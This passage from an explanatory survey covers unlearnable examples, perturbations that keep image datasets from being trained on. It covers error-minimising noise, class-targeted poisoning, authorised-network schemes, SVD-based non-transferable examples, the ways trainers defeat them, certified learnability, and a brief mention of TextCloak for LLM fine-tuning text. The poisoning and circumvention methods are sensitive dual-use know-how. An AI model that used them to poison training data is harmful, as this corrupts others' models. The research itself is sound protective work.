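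So a perturbation that fails to transfer can still greatly harm a learner. Nakkiran's perturbations probably cause some of this harm, as x₃ does in the toy model. But his attack picks directions that fool one trained network, which may be hard for a new network to learn. On CIFAR-10 with the same L∞ budget, his perturbations would lower accuracy by about 20 points, compared with about 75 for error-minimising noise.

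His perturbations would probably also be weakened more by the random flips, crops and colour changes that are routine in training, which undid nearly all of Crawford and colleagues' non-transferable examples. Huang and colleagues tried four kinds of augmentation against error-minimising noise, and the most effective restored accuracy to only 58.51%. Noise designed to act as a shortcut is therefore a better choice for an owner who wants one.

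Shortcuts reduce a classifier's accuracy to chance, but patterns of another class can push it below chance because the classifier learns real features under the wrong label. Fowl and colleagues compared the two kinds of protection directly on CIFAR-10 and got 6.25% accuracy with PGD and 19.85% with error-minimising noise.

Huang and colleagues had earlier concluded that per-image adversarial noise does not prevent learning at all. Their attack was probably too weak, because they used 20 steps of PGD while Fowl and colleagues used 250, and the number of steps mattered a lot in the later experiments.

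### Images that only an authorised network can learn from

These protections also prevent the owner from training on the published images. Ye and Wang (2024), in *Ungeneralizable Examples*, propose images from which one chosen network can learn and others can't. The owner first fixes that network's architecture and its exact starting weights. A second network then generates the perturbations, which can change each pixel value by up to 0.04, or about ten brightness levels. It trains on three losses:

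- Gradient matching. At several points in the authorised network's training, the perturbed images should produce nearly the same weight gradients as the originals. Training on either set then follows roughly the same path.
- Feature distance. This loss uses CLIP's representations of images and captions. It moves an image's representation away from that of the original and towards the caption for the least similar class.
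- Undistillation. The authorised network should classify the published images correctly, but its outputs on them should be of little use for training a copy.

The second loss resembles class-targeted poisoning because it adds patterns of a wrong class while the label stays correct. The first loss exempts the authorised network. With the feature-distance loss alone, that network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 22.59%.

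With all three losses, the authorised ResNet-18 reached 93.89%, compared with 95.05% on the original images. Four unauthorised networks reached between 26% and 36%. The lowest score came from another ResNet-18 that differed from the authorised one only in its starting weights. As in subliminal learning, the starting weights can determine whether a network is able to use a dataset.

Ye and Wang also let outsiders train their networks to imitate the authorised one. These copies reached 69% to 87% without the undistillation loss and 32% to 48% with it. Protection weakened when the owner authorised two networks, with two unauthorised ones then reaching 43% and 49%.

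The method has no formal guarantee, and it depends on keeping the architecture and starting weights secret, because anyone who learns them can train the authorised network themselves. Ye and Wang allow for outsiders who have the authorised network and its parameters. But once that network is trained, these outsiders already have an accurate classifier, and the undistillation loss only makes it harder to copy that ability into a different network.

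### Images that only an authorised model can read

*Catch-Only-One* uses "non-transferable examples" to control inference, the use of a trained model on new images. Their perturbations, unlike Nakkiran's, lie in directions that the chosen model ignores.

The first layer of a network multiplies the list of pixel values x by a table of weights W. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds directions in pixel space and a number for each that measures how strongly W amplifies it. Some of these numbers are usually zero or close to it. If the owner adds a change δ made up only of directions with an amplification of exactly zero, then

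W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ = Wx.

Every later layer receives the same numbers as before, so the model's answer can't change. Another model has different weights in its first layer, so it generally responds to δ.

In practice, the method also uses directions with very small amplification, up to a threshold τ. It draws a random number with standard deviation σ for each of k such directions. The researchers prove that the first layer's output then moves by less than

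τ√(kσ² + t)

with probability at least 1 − 2kσ⁴/t², for any t > 0. With their τ of 0.0001 and invented values of k = 100, σ = 1 and t = 50, the output moves by less than 0.0013 with a probability of at least 92%. The theorem covers only the first layer, but later layers should rarely turn so small a difference into a different answer.

A second theorem, on unauthorised models, is much less useful because it gives an upper limit on how differently the first layers of two models respond to an image, while guaranteeing that an unauthorised model fails would require a lower limit. The evidence that these models fail is therefore experimental, though strong. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 80.3% to 80.2% on images recoded for it, while four models of other designs scored 0.1% or less and a ResNet-50 with different weights scored 1.2%. The results were weakest for a SwinV2 transformer,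 whose accuracy fell from 80.9% to 71.7% on its own recoded images, while other models still classified up to 12.9% of them correctly.

The changes are far larger than in the other methods. At the standard setting, a pixel value typically changes by about 25 brightness levels, which people can easily see. The method would suit someone who uploads images to a particular online service and wants no other system to read them, but not an owner who wants to show people clean photographs and is worried about others training models on them.

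### What a trainer can do about it

Both poisons and shortcuts rely on faint patterns, so adversarial training weakens them. It restored accuracy to 83.01% on Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted poison and to about 79% on error-minimising noise. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) responded with noise that lowers the adversarial training loss. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on clean data. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy falls from 76.13% to 47.91%.

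Protection also matters less if the trainer has clean images from elsewhere. When Huang and colleagues protected 80% of CIFAR-10, a network trained on the whole dataset reached 86.85% accuracy, and one trained on only the clean 20% reached 84.30%. When Fowl and colleagues left only 10% clean, the corresponding accuracies were 85.34% and 82.30%. The protected images added only about three points in each case, so they hardly helped the trainer, but the trainer still got a good classifier.

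An owner who cares only about their own pictures might be satisfied with that. Huang and colleagues tested this case by protecting the photographs of 50 people in a face collection of more than 10,000. The trained system recognised those people in new photographs 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. But it could still tell fairly reliably whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned to compare faces from the photographs of everyone else.

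Many people now start training from a network pretrained on other images. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that this undermines most existing protections. Error-minimising noise held a ResNet-18 to 16.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it started from random weights, but one pretrained on ImageNet reached 61.82%. For a later method, designed to protect across training methods and datasets, accuracy rose from 10.67% to 82.72%, close to the 84.10% that the pretrained network reached with unprotected images. A pretrained network already responds to the shapes of real objects, so it can connect them with the labels without relying much on the noise.

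To counter this, Li, Xu and colleagues developed a method called BAIT, which makes one pattern for each class and alternates between two steps:

1. Train a pretrained network briefly on images that have their own class's pattern and the correct label.
2. Put another class's pattern on each image, for example the frog pattern on a dog, and adjust the pattern until the network answers "frog".

The pattern therefore has to outweigh the visible object. BAIT held the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40%, and to no more than 21.08% when the trainer added one of three common augmentations. Moderate image compression made little difference, but the heaviest setting raised accuracy to 68.08%. BAIT was weaker on harder data. In a test with 100 ImageNet classes, a network pretrained on 100 other classes still reached 24.22%, compared with 1% for random guessing.

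### Certified protection

All these results come from training particular networks and finding that they do badly, which doesn't rule out a better method. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tried to put a provable upper limit on a trainer's accuracy:

1. Train a network, the surrogate, on the protected images.
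2. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to all its weights, and measure the resulting network's accuracy on ordinary images. Do this 1,000 times.
3. Sort the accuracies and take the one at quantile Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Add a margin for the limited number of draws.

The result is the "certified (q, η)-learnability" of the dataset. If the surrogate's weights are moved by any L2 distance up to η and fresh random noise is then added, the resulting network is no more accurate than the certified value with probability at least q. For q = 0.9, η = 1 and σ = 0.8, the quantile is Φ(1.28 + 1.25), or about 0.994, so the limit is roughly the sixth-highest of the 1,000 accuracies before the margin is applied.

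Wang, Xue and colleagues also made a version of error-minimising noise that stays effective when a network's weights change at random. With the settings above, its certified value on CIFAR-10 was 13.43%, compared with 14.33% for the original noise.

This "provable" guarantee covers only weights drawn at random, whereas a trainer chooses weights deliberately. For the original noise, the researchers themselves found that fine-tuning on clean images could restore most of a network's accuracy without moving its weights beyond the certified distance. This is consistent with the guarantee because good weights can exist within that distance and still be so rare that 1,000 random draws miss them.

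Their own noise did better in a similar test. When they fine-tuned its surrogate on a fifth of the clean training images and limited how far the weights could move, accuracy rose only from 10.68% to 12.98%. Even fine-tuning on the test images raised it only to 15.31%. But they had trained that surrogate to withstand random changes to its weights, and someone who wants a useful classifier has no reason to train one that way.

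The recovery experiments also provide limited evidence about the protected images, because most of the recovered accuracy could have come from the clean ones. Fine-tuning on 5% to 10% of the clean training set raised the accuracy of a network trained on error-minimising noise from about 10% to nearly 80%. But in Fowl and colleagues' experiments, training on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 alone gave 82.30%.

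### Protection in 2026

Research on unlearnable examples has spread well beyond small photographs. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes work on making the noise more effective, more robust and more widely usable, including a method that protects images and their accompanying text together. *TextCloak* (2026) applies the idea to text that might be used to fine-tune a large language model, and tests it on instruction following and reasoning.

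*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed five kinds of protective perturbation for images, including unlearnable examples, and found little evidence of how well they work outside controlled benchmarks. It also found that researchers had tested most of them mainly against opponents who did not adapt to the protection, or adapted only weakly.

Zhang and colleagues also note that the owner must choose a perturbation when publishing an image and can't change it in copies that others have made, whereas a trainer can wait for better methods. Better noise can't remove this disadvantage. Anyone who protected photographs with the error-minimising noise of 2021 now faces trainers who start from pretrained networks.
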